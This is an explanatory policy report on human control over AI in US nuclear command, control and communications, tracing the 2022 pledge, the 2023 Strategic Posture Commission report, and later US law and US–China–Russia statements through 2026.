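# The Strategic Posture Commission on AI in US Nuclear Command, Control and Communications

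## Nuclear command and the human-in-the-loop pledge, up to 2022

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, procedures, facilities, sensors and links through which a US president receives warning of an attack, takes advice, and gives orders to the country's nuclear forces. In October 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan body created by Congress, called for urgent modernization of NC3 and said that any use of artificial intelligence for strategic purposes must include human decision-making. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), the administration's public statement of its nuclear policy, the Department of Defense had made a related promise to keep a human "in the loop". What such a promise rules out depends on what the network does and which parts of the work people do themselves.

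NC3 comprises some 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Together they must meet two competing demands. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe an "always/never" requirement: the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, whatever has happened to the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. The first demand creates most of the time pressure in the system, and most of the human checks serve the second.

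### From a warning to an order

If a missile left a silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would pick it up later, in mid-flight. No one authorizes any action during this detection stage.

The next step is assessment, which the Department of Defense describes in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. Staff compare the sensor data with intelligence and check their automated displays by speaking to the sensor sites over voice lines. They look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian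 command, then judges whether the warning is valid. For attacks outside North America, the assessment falls to the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is also responsible for US nuclear forces and for operating NC3.

The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the result on an emergency conference call. According to a companion Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the officials on the call describe the attack and explain the president's options. They advise the president but have no vote. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

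Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The president would choose from prepared war plans, reportedly in the "football", a satchel that a military aide keeps close by. If there is time, the president could instead ask STRATCOM to draw up another option. Codes on a card, the "biscuit", prove the president's identity to officers at the Pentagon. The order then goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which carries it out by sending emergency action messages to missile crews, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the command posts on the ground, crews aboard E-6B aircraft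 can relay the order and launch the land-based missiles remotely.

A missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the call and the transmission of the order would all have to fit within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

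That deadline applies only if the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. In the option planners call launch under attack, the United States fires its land-based missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it destroys them. A president could also wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and missiles on submarines might survive a strike on US territory. The Congressional Research Service describes a long-running dispute over whether to keep the prompt option. Critics point to several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and argue that a president who could not fire quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that no president is likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

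The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) took a position between the two. The United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it, because its forces can withstand a first strike. In the most plausible scenarios, there would be time for full deliberation. That is reassuring, but engineers also have to build for the worst case, where software that saves minutes looks most attractive.

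Software already does much of the work in nuclear command and control. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) draws on public documents to map where that software operates today and where newer AI might be added.

| Step | Software already at work | Where newer AI could be added |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signal processing looks for signs of a launch and raises an alert above preset thresholds | Faster pattern recognition to separate threats from normal activity |
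| Assessment | Algorithms merge the sensor feeds and compute each missile's path, likely impact point and time to target | Fusion of more kinds of data; telling warheads from decoys; fewer false alarms |
| Conference | Command-center programs track the readiness of forces and lay out options with their consequences | Recommended courses of action; strike options that change as intelligence comes in |
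| Decision | None: the president decides | None: the final call stays with humans |
| Order and execution | Programs compose authenticated emergency messages once a human has decided | Finding routes for messages through a damaged or jammed network |

The right-hand column is partly inference, since much of NC3 is secret. Saltini and colleagues also think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has already begun, though their evidence for this is thinner. They cite STRATCOM's declared interest and agreements under which the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such testing falls far short of a commander relying on a model during an attack.

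### A system due for replacement

For decades, much of NC3 was poorly suited to modern software. *Information Technology*, 2016 testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the best-known example. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which coordinated missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft, ran on an IBM Series/1, a 1970s computer, and used 8-inch floppy disks. Its main function was to send and receive emergency action messages, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported, and spare parts had become hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman said it remained in use because, "in short, it still works." The department planned to update the system's data storage and terminals by the end of fiscal year 2017, so the floppy disks are now in its past, but they show how long a part could stay in service.

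Other parts of NC3 also date from the 1970s. The military launched its Defense Support Program warning satellites in that decade and began deploying their successors only in 2011. The E-4B, the president's flying command post if ground centers are destroyed, is a Boeing 747 of 1970s design. Cortino and Murphy trace the problem to the way NC3 grew, with separate services adding pieces for separate missions, which left what many people call a "patchwork." They add that the last significant upgrade of equipment and facilities came in the 1980s, and that the national focus moved to counterterrorism after the Cold War. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, including new warning satellites, communications satellites and command aircraft.

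The modernization program also replaces 1980s-era technology with digital systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, and the Department of Defense handbook requires that modern systems be able to operate on internet-like networks. Cortino and Murphy question whether such networks have been tested enough for a nuclear war, when electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks and strikes on satellites could all come at once. Digital systems also make AI easier to use. A program that compares satellite data with radar tracks and intelligence reports needs access to all of them in digital form, which the old dedicated equipment rarely provided. Saltini and colleagues therefore treat the modernization as the main chance to build AI into the system.

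### How the policy became public

US policy had long required the president's explicit authorization for any use of nuclear weapons, which implied but did not state that a human must make the decision. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body separate from the strategic posture commission of 2023, addressed this in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the United States state clearly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, include that statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment.

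The AI commission argued that Russia and China would have less reason to automate their own launch systems if they worried less about a surprise strike launched by an American machine. It compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side takes a dangerous step because it expects the other to. It also conceded that nobody could verify pledges to keep humans in the loop. That weakens the argument a good deal, because it depends on each country's confidence in the others, and a declaration alone adds only a little confidence. A footnote adds that leaders who trust machines more than their own subordinates to carry out a launch order might automate the launch whatever their rivals do.

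In another footnote, which matters more for what came later, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said it wanted AI to assist with early warning, launch detection, and checking sensors against one another to weed out false alarms. The commission therefore favored more AI in the stages leading up to authorization, although it asked that only humans authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

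The public commitments followed in 2022, beginning with Britain's. In a defense AI strategy that June, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). On July 29, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made the pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and presented it as long-standing policy. Russia and China, the two countries the AI commission had most wanted to bring in, were not parties to the paper, which sharply criticized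 Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

The American pledge came in the NPR that October. The Department of Defense promised that, in all cases, a human would stay "in the loop" during "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The pledge closes a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized launch, directly after the passage on launch under attack, so it reads as another safeguard against unintended war. It was one administration's policy, and a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

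### What the pledge covers

The AI commission had asked for a promise about only the authorization step, but the NPR pledge covers much more. "Informing" covers the work before the president decides: the detection, the NORAD commander's assessment, and the briefing on the conference call. "Executing" covers everything afterward, from writing the message to the crew's launch. The pledge applies to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it. Because it mentions neither AI nor autonomy, it applies as much to a forty-year-old alerting program as to a language model.

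None of this bans AI in those stages. Nine pages later, the same document lists "advanced decision support technology" among the means of strengthening NC3. The two passages are compatible if a human stays involved in every critical action, but what that condition permits depends largely on the terms "in the loop" and "critical", which the Department of Defense did not define.

One unclear term in the pledge is "critical". The NORAD commander's assessment of an incoming attack counts as critical on any reading. A filter that classes a faint heat source as harmless and drops it is a harder case, because no human sees what it discarded, and missing a real launch this way would leave the president badly informed. If every such automated judgment counted as critical, existing practice would already break the pledge, since software sorts signals and raises alerts without human approval. The pledge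 therefore requires a line between critical and routine actions, but the public text does not specify where that line is or who draws it.

The other is "in the loop", a phrase borrowed from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the machine can act by itself and the operator can only step in to stop it. The "in the loop" definition works well enough for a weapon that an operator fires, but it fits "executing" only tolerably and "informing" hardly at all, because an officer who assesses a warning doesn't select a target or authorize a shot. Other Pentagon policy doesn't supply a meaning either. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) found the phrase nowhere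 else in the department's strategy and policy. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) observes that in ordinary use the phrase conveys only "a degree of direct human involvement".

The degree of human involvement required makes a practical difference. Under a strict reading, a person must be able to examine the software's output, check it against other information, and reject it before it moves up the chain. A looser reading only requires a person at each station to pass the output along. The three-power wording leans toward the strict reading, since "control" implies the power to change an outcome, but the three governments left that word undefined too. A NORAD commander with two minutes and a confident assessment on screen could satisfy the looser reading just by agreeing with it, and people tend to agree with machines more readily than they should.

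## What the commission's 2023 report says about NC3 and AI

The strategic posture commission published its report, *America's Strategic Posture*, on October 12, 2023. A year earlier, the Department of Defense had promised to keep a human "in the loop" but had not defined the phrase. The commission could have defined it, at least for nuclear command, but Congress had given it a much larger job, and the report discusses AI in only a few passages.

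Congress created the commission in section 1687 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* quotes the mandate, which called for a threat assessment, a "detailed review of nuclear weapons policy, strategy, and force structure", and recommendations to the president and Congress. The twelve members met between July 2022 and August 2023. Madelyn Creedon, the chair, had been the second-ranking official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains warheads. Jon Kyl, the vice chair, was a former Republican senator. Other members included John Hyten, a retired general who had commanded STRATCOM, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the US negotiation of the New START treaty with Russia.

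The commissioners worked by consensus, so members who had long disagreed about arms control and the size of the arsenal had to find wording they could all accept. The Atlantic Council's *There's a new, more dangerous, and more competitive environment afoot* counts 131 findings and 81 recommendations in the report. Most of them follow from the claim that between 2027 and 2035 the United States will face two nuclear peers, Russia and China, rather than the one its planners had long assumed.

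### NC3 and the time to decide

On page 34 the commission describes NC3 modernization as "urgently required". The two-peer claim explains part of the urgency. A war that began with China over Taiwan might draw in Russia, or the reverse, leaving two regional commands fighting at once, each with its own view of what a nuclear threat or strike would achieve. The commission says on page 35 that the regional commands must be able to plan together. This requires shared data and fast communication among headquarters that have usually planned for separate wars. A war in both regions would also make the president's decisions harder, since an option that looks sensible in Europe could have bad effects in the Pacific.

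On page 48, the commission asks for enough money to keep existing NC3 systems running past their planned retirement dates, a point the Congressional Research Service also highlights in its summary. The old systems are needed because new satellites and aircraft often arrive late, and an aging warning system is better than a gap in warning. Old and new systems will therefore operate side by side for years, and AI software meant to draw on the whole network will have to work with both.

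The commission also wants the cyber defense of NC3 to be a priority (p. 73). Some of the old equipment is hard to attack because it connects to few other systems. Digital replacements lose part of that protection, and each additional source a program combines gives an intruder another place to feed it false data.

Two other passages bear more directly on human judgment, although they concern sensors and missiles. On page 83 the commission argues that resilient warning systems and NC3 lower the risk of misreading an attack. If a warning satellite stops transmitting during a crisis, commanders must guess whether it has malfunctioned or a strike has begun, unless enough other sensors still cover the same area to show whether any missiles are in the air.

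The commission lists continuing to avoid reliance on launch under attack among the aims of US nuclear posture (p. 47). The NPR had taken the same position a year earlier, but the commission worried that a second peer would make it harder to maintain. A president can wait out an attack only if enough weapons would survive it and an order could still reach them. Larger Chinese forces could destroy more of the weapons, and strikes on satellites and command posts could block the order. A president who doubted either condition would feel pressure to launch within the half hour before the warheads landed. Better NC3, even without AI, therefore gives the president more time because it makes a late decision as workable as an early one.

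This is the commission's most useful contribution to human control, though the commission did not describe it that way. A president with hours to decide can ask for a second assessment, call the other side's leader, or wait to see whether anything explodes, while a president with six minutes mostly has to accept or reject what is on the screen.

Some of the commission's other advice works against this. It recommended planning to put several warheads on each new Sentinel land-based missile. A silo with several warheads is a more attractive target than a silo with one, and more warheads would be lost if it were hit, so a president would have a stronger reason to fire first. The commission also recommended studying road-mobile missiles and preparing to keep part of the bomber fleet on continuous alert. Those steps would make forces harder to destroy on the ground and so reduce the pressure to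 launch early. The net effect on decision time depends on which of these recommendations the country carries out.

### What the commission wrote about AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months after the commission began meeting, and the commission's report mentions generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, as a possible aid to US nuclear forces (page 35).

On page 71, the commission comes closer to the work of NC3 when it writes that pattern recognition could help inform leaders faster. In a warning center, this could mean a program that compares a new heat signature with thousands of past launches, or one that detects that mobile missiles have left their garrisons in an unusual way. Both tasks belong to the "informing" half of the NPR pledge. The commission treats speed as a benefit, which it can be if the minutes saved in analysis go to the people deciding. It can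 also leave them worse off if commanders come to expect an answer in seconds and drop the slower checks.

On the same page, the commission says that strategic uses of technology require the "deliberate incorporation of human decision-making". On page 73 it asks for research funding to keep the United States at the front in fields such as AI and quantum computing, so that a rival's advance does not take the country by surprise. On page 86, in the discussion of risk reduction, it calls for a review of potentially destabilizing technologies.

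Together, these passages favor adopting AI on a condition, though how much that condition requires is less clear. Its strongest word, "deliberate," implies that engineers and commanders should decide in advance where a person comes in, rather than leave the human role to whatever the software allows. But "incorporation" only means that human decision-making is part of the process. The commission did not specify which decisions people must make, how much information they need, or whether they can overrule the machine.

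The statement is also about strategic technology in general. Its condition applies to nuclear launch, which is an obvious strategic use, but the commission did not write it as a rule for nuclear launch. In this respect, the statement differs from the NPR pledge.

| | NPR pledge, 2022 | Commission's statement, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use | Strategic uses of technology, nuclear or otherwise |
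| What it asks for | A human "in the loop" in all cases | "Deliberate incorporation of human decision-making" |
| Standing | Policy of one administration | Advice to the president and Congress |
| Main gap | No definition of "critical" or "in the loop" | No indication of where in the process a human must decide |

A warning system could detect a launch, judge it to be real and send that judgment straight to the president, with no officer assessing it first. If the president then decided how to respond, this could easily be read as meeting the commission's condition, since a human made the most important decision. It would break the NPR pledge, because judging whether an attack is real is critical to informing the president and no human took part in that judgment. The commission's wording therefore gives less protection than the pledge at the stage where the commission expects AI to be useful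 (p. 71).

The commission's principle is broader than the Pentagon's pledge in the NPR, though vaguer about nuclear use. For example, an automated cyberattack on another country's warning satellites could start a nuclear crisis without involving any presidential decision on nuclear use. The NPR pledge would hardly apply to such an attack, but the commission's condition would apply if the attack counts as a strategic use of technology. The same is true of a missile defense system that chooses its own targets.

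### What is missing

In its passages on nuclear forces, technology and risk reduction, the Strategic Posture Commission makes no recommendation on AI inside NC3 and does not repeat the NPR pledge. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already called in 2021 for a rule that only humans may authorize a nuclear launch. The Strategic Posture Commission cites that body in these passages on innovation and procurement, but not on nuclear weapons. The risk-reduction measures on page 86 do not include a norm of human control like the one in the 2022 three-power paper.

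One innocent explanation is that the commissioners, who were charged with proposing changes to the US posture, saw no need to discuss a year-old pledge that was already official policy and that nobody in Washington was disputing. Consensus drafting could also have had this effect, since twelve people can more easily agree on a general sentence about human decision-making than on a rule about which warning functions software may perform. Both explanations are guesses about motive. Neither suggests that the commission opposed the pledge, which it had no power to revoke as an advisory body.

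The omission still mattered because the commission was writing for Congress, which could have put the pledge into law. The report gave lawmakers only a principle, while a specific recommendation on AI in NC3, backed by a bipartisan commission, would have given them a text to start from.

### Critics and commissioners

Outside critics focused on the arsenal. In *The Strategic Posture Commission's Amazing Trip Back to the Future*, Mauroni (2023) found the group's endorsement of a significant increase in conventional and nuclear forces all the more surprising because its membership was evenly split between the parties. In *Risky Business*, Lynn Rusten of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, criticized recommendations that the piece describes as costly and potentially destabilizing.

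The second charge is about weapons, but it also matters for NC3. A US buildup that looked to Russia or China like preparation for a first strike would add to the pressure to automate that the AI commission warned of in 2021. The commission in effect replies that Russia and China have already built up their forces and that weak US forces would tempt an attack. The dispute is about how rivals read American intentions, so technical arguments about command systems cannot settle it.

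The criticism about cost is hard to test against the report because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the commission gave no cost estimates. Franklin Miller, a commissioner and former Pentagon official, instead stressed the need to carry out nuclear modernization on time and to explain to the public which vital interests are at stake, in the National Institute for Public Policy's *An Interview with Hon. Franklin C. Miller* (2024). For NC3, the case for finishing on time is strong, since each year of delay means another year of paying to maintain the old network.

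Creedon and Kyl focused on whether the government could deliver. In written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023), a week after the report was published, they described worker shortages, supply chain limits and inadequate infrastructure at the Pentagon and the NNSA. They told the House Armed Services Committee in written testimony that November that government research had once been "uniformly on the cutting edge", but that the private sector had taken over that role in many areas. They said the two departments would have to change how they buy things to work with the private sector.

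AI is a clear case of that shift. Private companies build the leading models, mainly for customers who have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If the Pentagon wants human decision-making in a system built around such a model, it has to turn the principle into a specification that a supplier can meet and a tester can check. The commission's phrase provides very little detail for such a specification, which might require, for instance, that an officer can always open the raw sensor data behind an assessment, or that the system records every signal it discards.

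### NC3 modernization since 2023

The Congressional Budget Office's $154 billion estimate comes closest to pricing the commission's NC3 advice, because it covers both upkeep and replacement, which the commission asked for together on page 48. The estimate projects spending and does not show how much of the new network works.

The obstacles are partly organizational. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) finds that responsibility for acquiring NC3 is fragmented. Program managers also have to fit their systems to other large Pentagon efforts, including Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to connect all the services' sensors and forces, and to new "hybrid" satellite arrangements. Each connection can bring in useful data, but it can also make a nuclear system depend on equipment that its managers neither bought nor tested. The paper describes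 the move from analog to digital technology as a source of speed and resilience, but also of "unprecedented vulnerabilities" in cyberspace, in orbit and across the electronic spectrum.

It also links AI to NC3 modernization more explicitly than the commission did. It argues that modernization must bring AI into NC3 in ways that strengthen resilience, "ensure meaningful human control" and preserve strategic stability. This makes human control a test of whether modernization has succeeded, but fragmented buying makes that test hard to apply. One office may buy a sensor, another the software that filters its data, and a third the display in the command center. Each office could keep a person at its own stage, and the officer at the end of the chain could still have no way to find out what the earlier stages left out.

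## US law and US–China statements on human control, 2023 to 2026

The Strategic Posture Commission left others to decide which parts of nuclear command must stay in human hands. Between 2023 and 2026, two US presidents, other US officials, Congress, China and Russia all addressed the question. Nearly all of the resulting texts keep a leader's decision on using nuclear weapons under human control, but fewer cover the work of informing that leader, where AI is most likely to be used.

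### The sentence missing from the final declaration

On February 16, 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department proposed principles on military AI for other governments to endorse. One principle extended the three-power pledge of 2022 to every state by saying that governments should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this principle a "cardinal proposal" of the document.

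The United States removed its broadest language on human control from the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, its main international text on military AI. The final version is dated November 9, 2023, less than a month after the commission reported, and none of its ten principles mentions nuclear weapons.

One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that most of the governments Washington hoped to sign up have no nuclear weapons, and some object to any text that treats nuclear use as a normal sovereign decision. Forty-seven states had endorsed the shorter text by the time the Pentagon published Vergun's news article, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

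The remaining text is still useful for nuclear command, although it doesn't contain the word "nuclear". Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications". People who use military AI should have enough training to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Armed forces should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would all apply in a missile warning center. But the endorsing states only promise to carry out the measures and publish "appropriate information" about doing so, and nobody inspects the results.

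### Asking China and Russia to match the pledge

In 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said in an online briefing that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. Dean suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, could adopt the norm together.

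China had a chance to do so that September, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The "Blueprint for Action" adopted there restored the sentence missing from the political declaration, including the part about "informing". AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the blueprint was not binding and that China did not sign it. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries at the summit did, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

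In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework on AI in national security that prohibited federal agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human from the loop in actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. This provision covers the same actions as the 2022 pledge, but it is an explicit prohibition rather than a statement of intent. The framework is the strictest of the American texts, but it still does not define "critical", and a president can withdraw it because it is executive policy.

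### Lima, November 16, 2024

Two months after Seoul, China agreed to a narrower statement when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two governments had never made this statement before.

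The commission had found China unwilling to discuss nuclear risk, and a year later the Chinese president endorsed a sentence about it. His endorsement was the main achievement. The sentence did not stop anything that either country was about to do, as Sullivan acknowledged. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he said.

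The Chinese government published two accounts of the meeting. The main one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), puts the nuclear sentence near the end and omits the sentence that follows it in the American account, on developing military AI prudently. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that this placement may reflect Beijing's reluctance. The ministry's second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), weakens that reading. Released about three and a half hours later, it lists the nuclear sentence among the meeting's "common understandings" and includes the sentence on military AI. The two governments reported the same agreement in substance.

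In Seoul, China declined a text covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision, but in Lima it accepted one covering only the decision. China may have had other reasons for staying out of the multilateral Seoul document, so the difference doesn't prove that Beijing objected to the word "informing". Still, the version that both countries accept, like the commission's wording, leaves out AI that assesses a warning.

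Neither government defined "human control" in Lima. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds limited clarity about what governments in general mean by "human control", "meaningful human control" or a human "in" or "on" the loop.

The two presidents also did not arrange any verification. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether an officer in a command post does more than accept a computer's recommendation. Each side has to take the other's word for it, the same weakness that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged in its own 2021 proposal.

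Follow-up was the part the governments could most control, but they seem to have done little. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump, then president-elect, would continue the agreement, Sullivan said the White House had no assurances. Twenty months later, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

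Measures that require far less openness than discussing command software, such as advance notice of missile tests, have also stalled. On July 6, 2026, China tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile and reportedly gave the United States little advance notice. Such notice matters to early warning because officers who expect a test are less likely to mistake it for an attack.

### China and no first use

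China's reluctance is consistent with its nuclear policy. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has long urged the other nuclear powers to make the same promise. From that position, the American proposal looks incomplete. It covers who decides to use nuclear weapons but not when they may be used, so a person could start a nuclear war while complying with it.

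A country that would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation has less need for speed, and so less reason to automate any part of its nuclear command and control. But a no-first-use promise is as hard to verify as a human-control promise, and it does not define what counts as an attack. If China ever planned to fire after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed, its leaders would depend on sensors and software, just as a US president would when launching under attack. Keeping the promise would then depend on the warning being accurate.

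A trade of one pledge for the other looks unlikely. Senior Pentagon officials reaffirmed in August 2026 that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in an emergency, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack on itself or its allies (Arms Control Association, 2026). Chinese officials decline to join nuclear talks, saying their arsenal is smaller than those of Russia and the United States.

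In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government wrote that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control to prevent unauthorized actions, according to the Arms Control Association. This covers more weapons than the Lima sentence. But a commander can bear responsibility for an outcome without having understood or influenced it, so "ultimate responsibility" may be a weaker requirement than control.

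### What Congress put into law

In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which did not pass. Its sponsors said it would essentially write the Pentagon's 2022 policy into law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*.

Congress passed *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* as a short section of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed on December 23, 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting. The section has two parts. In the first, a "sense of Congress", lawmakers welcome AI as a way to strengthen "critical strategic communications and early warning networks", make planning more efficient and improve the modeling of nuclear warheads. They add that particular care is needed so that AI does not make the country's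 most important strategic assets easier to compromise.

The second part states, as US policy, that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress names three areas where it might: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Validation means the checks by which a missile crew knows that an order is genuine, and these checks matter more now that software can imitate a voice.

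The 2022 pledge had covered both informing and executing the president's decisions, but Congress kept only "execution." If an AI program wrote and ranked the list of strike options, and the president picked the first one without any officer having reviewed the list, the principle of positive human action would still be met as long as people sent the order and turned the keys. Congress had considered the earlier stages, since it endorsed AI in early warning in the same section, but it attached no human role to them.

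Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The group also says the section keeps final authorization firmly under human control. The first claim is too strong, given the October framework. The second fairly describes what Congress intended, but section 1638 assumes the president's authorization and regulates what comes after it.

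The provision is also soft law. It uses the word "should" and contains no penalty, reporting duty or condition on funding. A future administration that ignored it would face awkward questions at a hearing, and possibly a stricter law the following year. But repealing it takes another act of Congress, so it is harder to remove than a sentence in a policy review. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still listed the 2024 text as Congress's position.

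Congress was firmer about the commission's report. According to the Arms Control Association, the act for fiscal year 2026 again requires annual briefings on how the Pentagon is carrying out the commission's recommendations, and it withholds certain spending until the briefings begin. The commission made no recommendation on AI inside NC3, so the Pentagon can meet this requirement without mentioning the subject.

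### The pledge under the Trump administration

The second Trump administration has kept the human-in-the-loop pledge but avoided most international texts on military AI. In late 2025 the United States voted against a resolution, adopted by the UN General Assembly, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. At the next summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Neither China nor the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, signed it, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

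The administration kept the pledge despite those refusals. In a May 2026 national report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The 2022 pledge required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing, and the new one drops those four words. This might make the pledge stronger, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it routine. But if the pledge now applies to "informing" as a whole rather than to each critical action, one officer somewhere in the warning process could be enough to satisfy it, which would make it weaker. The administration may also have just been shortening a long sentence. Under any of these readings, the pledge still covers "informing", which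 makes the American position broader than the Lima statement or section 1638.

In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help staff analyze and interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander did not specify which systems use AI, and they may not include missile warning, since STRATCOM has many other responsibilities.

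A Nuclear Strategy Review now under way could change the pledge again. Officials said in August 2026 that US policy on when to use nuclear weapons would stay the same, but that policy is separate from the question of human control.

Russia has made its own promises but resisted shared definitions. Its 2026 report to the same treaty conference states that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, with strict oversight by the top leadership. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. This is accurate, and applies to the American wording too, but it could equally be a reason to define the terms. The prospects for agreeing on definitions are poor in any case. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic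 forces, expired in February 2026, and six months later a Russian official said the two governments were not in contact on strategic stability.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed at the White House on September 24 to set up a channel for AI safety incidents. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by China's account, Xi proposed continuing a dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse.

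The phrase in that title refers to AI in general, and no public information ties the channel to nuclear forces. The channel could still help in a nuclear crisis. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's warning network, a quick call might persuade officials that the intrusion was not the start of an attack, provided that someone was willing to admit whose agent it was.

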